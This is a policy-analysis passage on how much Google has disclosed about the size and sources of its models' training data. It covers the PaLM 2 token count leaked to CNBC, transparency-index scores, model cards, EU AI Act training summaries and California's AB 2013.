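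CNBC had published its article four months before the cutoff, but the leak couldn't raise Google's score because the researchers counted only what developers had disclosed themselves. Google had published no token count for PaLM 2, so it presumably got no point for data size. The rule is a sensible way to judge companies, since Google shouldn't get credit for a disclosure it didn't choose to make, but it means the score understates what the public knew about the model.

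For the 2024 edition, companies submitted their own reports and could include previously unpublished information. The average score rose to 58, but Google again scored zero for data size, this time for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In 2025 the average fell to 40.69, and Google's score fell by 6 points. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

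The 6-point fall doesn't reliably show that Google became more secretive, because the researchers changed many of the questions in 2025. For example, they split an earlier question about data sources into two, one about languages and one about subject areas. A company that withholds both now misses two points instead of one, and Google missed both.

Google's individual answers are more informative than its total. It earned 5 of the 20 points for data in 2025, according to its report on the Stanford CRFM site. The points were for:

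- naming its web crawlers and explaining how site owners can block them
- telling users that their data may be used in training
- identifying the models that generate its synthetic data, meaning training data written by AI
- explaining the purpose of that synthetic data
- explaining why it filters its training data.

It got nothing for the five questions about the data's size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability.

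Developers had to give the data size to only one significant figure. The example answer was "4 trillion tokens", which is also PaLM 2's leaked count of 3.6 trillion, rounded. The answer had to cover only data used in training, not data the developer had collected but didn't use, so an official answer for PaLM 2 would have settled whether 3.6 trillion was the size of the dataset or the amount Google used.

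### Model cards

Google publishes many more documents about its models than it did in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 28 cards for Gemini models alone, but the cards for recent models contain little about training data. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the pre-training data as a "large-scale, diverse collection of data" from many domains. Google used the same description in its 2025 answers to the index and listed public web documents, code, images, audio and video. That description would fit almost any large model that handles images and sound. For PaLM, by contrast, Google had given the percentage of text from each type of source.

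In November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in the introduction to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card had more essential information than earlier ones, and said it hoped more detail about the training dataset would help developers. But in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for openness online, called Google's description of the data very brief and largely consistent with what the company had published for previous models.

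Some model cards refer readers to another card for training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states in its training-data entry that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. This avoids repetition, but readers who want to know what the model was trained on have to look up the cards of earlier models.

Google DeepMind updated its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, part of the newest Gemini generation, on 13 October 2026. That month it also issued the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which has about a page on model training in a chapter on safety measures. Much of the report covers tests for dangerous misuse. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family, on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

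Google has also faced criticism for publishing a model card late. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, which appeared to violate Google's promises to governments. The commitments Google had signed at a summit in Seoul included public transparency about how it carried out safety evaluations, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

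Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and saw signs of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was available. British lawmakers later made a similar complaint in an open letter, and Google again said it was keeping its commitments.

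The critics were reasonable to object to the timing, since a safety document is most useful before people start using the model. But the dispute was about safety tests, and outsiders would have learned no more about the amount of training text if Google had published the model card on time with its usual paragraph on training data.

### The EU's training summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to give the size of the training data, describe its sources and explain how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. The summary is meant mainly to help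 copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it doesn't have to be a full technical account.

For text, the template has three size bands, with boundaries at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, and the developer ticks one of them. PaLM 2's 3.6 trillion tokens would fall in the middle band, as would the training text of GPT-3, LLaMA, Chinchilla and the original PaLM. Had the rule existed in 2023, Google could have complied with it for both PaLM models without revealing that it had increased the training text nearly fivefold. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes this part of the template. The think tank had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the EU's AI Office chose broad ranges.

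Google will probably never publish such a summary for PaLM 2, which it replaced long ago. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site.

Google was slow to comply for Gemini 3 Pro. In March 2026, four months after the model's release, researchers writing in Tech Policy Press found that Google, OpenAI and xAI had still not published summaries using the template. The first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, a month before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. The Commission can now restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

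Google ticked the top band for text in its Gemini 3 Pro summary, according to *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language article comparing that summary with the one for Google's open model Gemma 4. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online dataset of such summaries, also lists Gemini 3 Pro in the top band. Google therefore trained the model on at least 2.8 times as much text as the leaked figure gives for PaLM 2. This isn't surprising, since Meta had reportedly used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 well before then.

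Google disclosed less about its sources. According to Park, the template requires developers to identify their large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled. Google named no datasets or domains, and described both in general terms as covering the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A publisher couldn't tell from this whether its site was included.

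The EU summary does contain some new information. In 2025, Google gave the index no specific sources of user data. In the summary, it states that it trains models on data from people who use its products, such as their chats with Gemini Apps. It also names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data.

But the second disclosure is hard to interpret because Google wrote one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which runs from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The original Gemini 3 Pro couldn't have learned from finished Gemini 3 models because none existed yet, so Google presumably means that later models in the family did. Google doesn't make clear which ones.

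*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, criticizes this approach, arguing that a single document obscures which data Google used for which model. It points out that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. The researchers also found the summaries very hard to locate, and came across Google's on a dedicated page only after a lot of manual searching. None of the developers they assessed had named the specific websites it crawled.

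AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later and longer set of assessments, gives Google's summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The usefulness grade is slightly better than the D+ that most of the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries got. Much smaller developers did far better. One summary from the French company Pleias, for example, got an A+ on both measures.

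AIAL also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The Google count may be too high, because one of the 14 appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its family summary, and Google could argue that the same summary covers several of the others. Gemini 4 isn't on any of AIAL's lists.

Regulators may settle such questions. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information under the new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is also investigating whether companies have followed the rule on training summaries.

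### California's law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, and the first summaries were due by 1 January 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The summaries must include the sources or owners of the datasets and the approximate number of data points, according to AGORA.

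A data point isn't necessarily a token, so if a developer counted each document as one data point, the total would be a poor measure of the amount of text. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism of its own and doesn't address trade secrets. Another firm, Perkins Coie, cites a legislative analysis that predicted enforcement under the state's unfair competition law. It isn't clear what Google has published under AB 2013.

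Two better-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal with safety frameworks and incident reports. They wouldn't fill this gap.

### Leaks, estimates and official figures

The figure leaked to CNBC for PaLM 2 is more precise than any Google has disclosed for Gemini 3 Pro under European law. The table shows what is known about how much text Google used to train five of its models.

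| Model | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 780 billion tokens | Google, voluntarily |
| PaLM 2 | 3.6 trillion tokens | Leak to CNBC |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No official figure | Zero for data size on the 2024 index |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No official figure | Zero for data size on the 2025 index |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 trillion tokens | Google, under EU law |

The leaked PaLM 2 figure is precise, but nobody outside CNBC can check the documents behind it, whereas Google is answerable to a regulator for its statement about Gemini 3 Pro. Leaks also depend on a source's willingness to take a risk, so they can't provide comparable figures for one model after another. Voluntary reports can be both precise and official, as with PaLM, but a company can stop providing them at any time.

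Outsiders have estimated some of what Google doesn't disclose, with large errors. Soon after Gemini 3 Pro's release, lifearchitect (2025) estimated in the newsletter *The Memo* that the model was trained on about 100 trillion tokens. The estimate was based on the model's price, comparisons with similar models, Google's supply of chips and the number of users. It is consistent with Google's EU summary, as is any number above 10 trillion. It also counts tokens "seen" in training, which may exceed the size of the dataset.

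Such estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and averaging them won't remove the error if outsiders share mistaken assumptions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. He corrected them without giving exact figures, stating that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Google could similarly confirm that the leaked token count for PaLM 2 is roughly right.

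### Did the CNBC report change anything?

There is no clear evidence that the CNBC report influenced policy or changed what Google discloses. In 2025, the company still declined to disclose the size of its training data to the index, and it started giving a size range for Gemini's data only when the law required it.

Others have a better claim to have influenced that duty. Wan and colleagues write that the EU incorporated the 2023 index into the AI Act's transparency requirements, and that the index contributed to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. Open Future says the AI Office adopted its classification of data sources for the template. Both groups are describing their own influence, so they may overstate it, but specific rules do resemble each group's proposals. The CNBC report may have added to general concern about secrecy in 2023, though OpenAI's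 silence about GPT-4 had already drawn attention to the issue that March.
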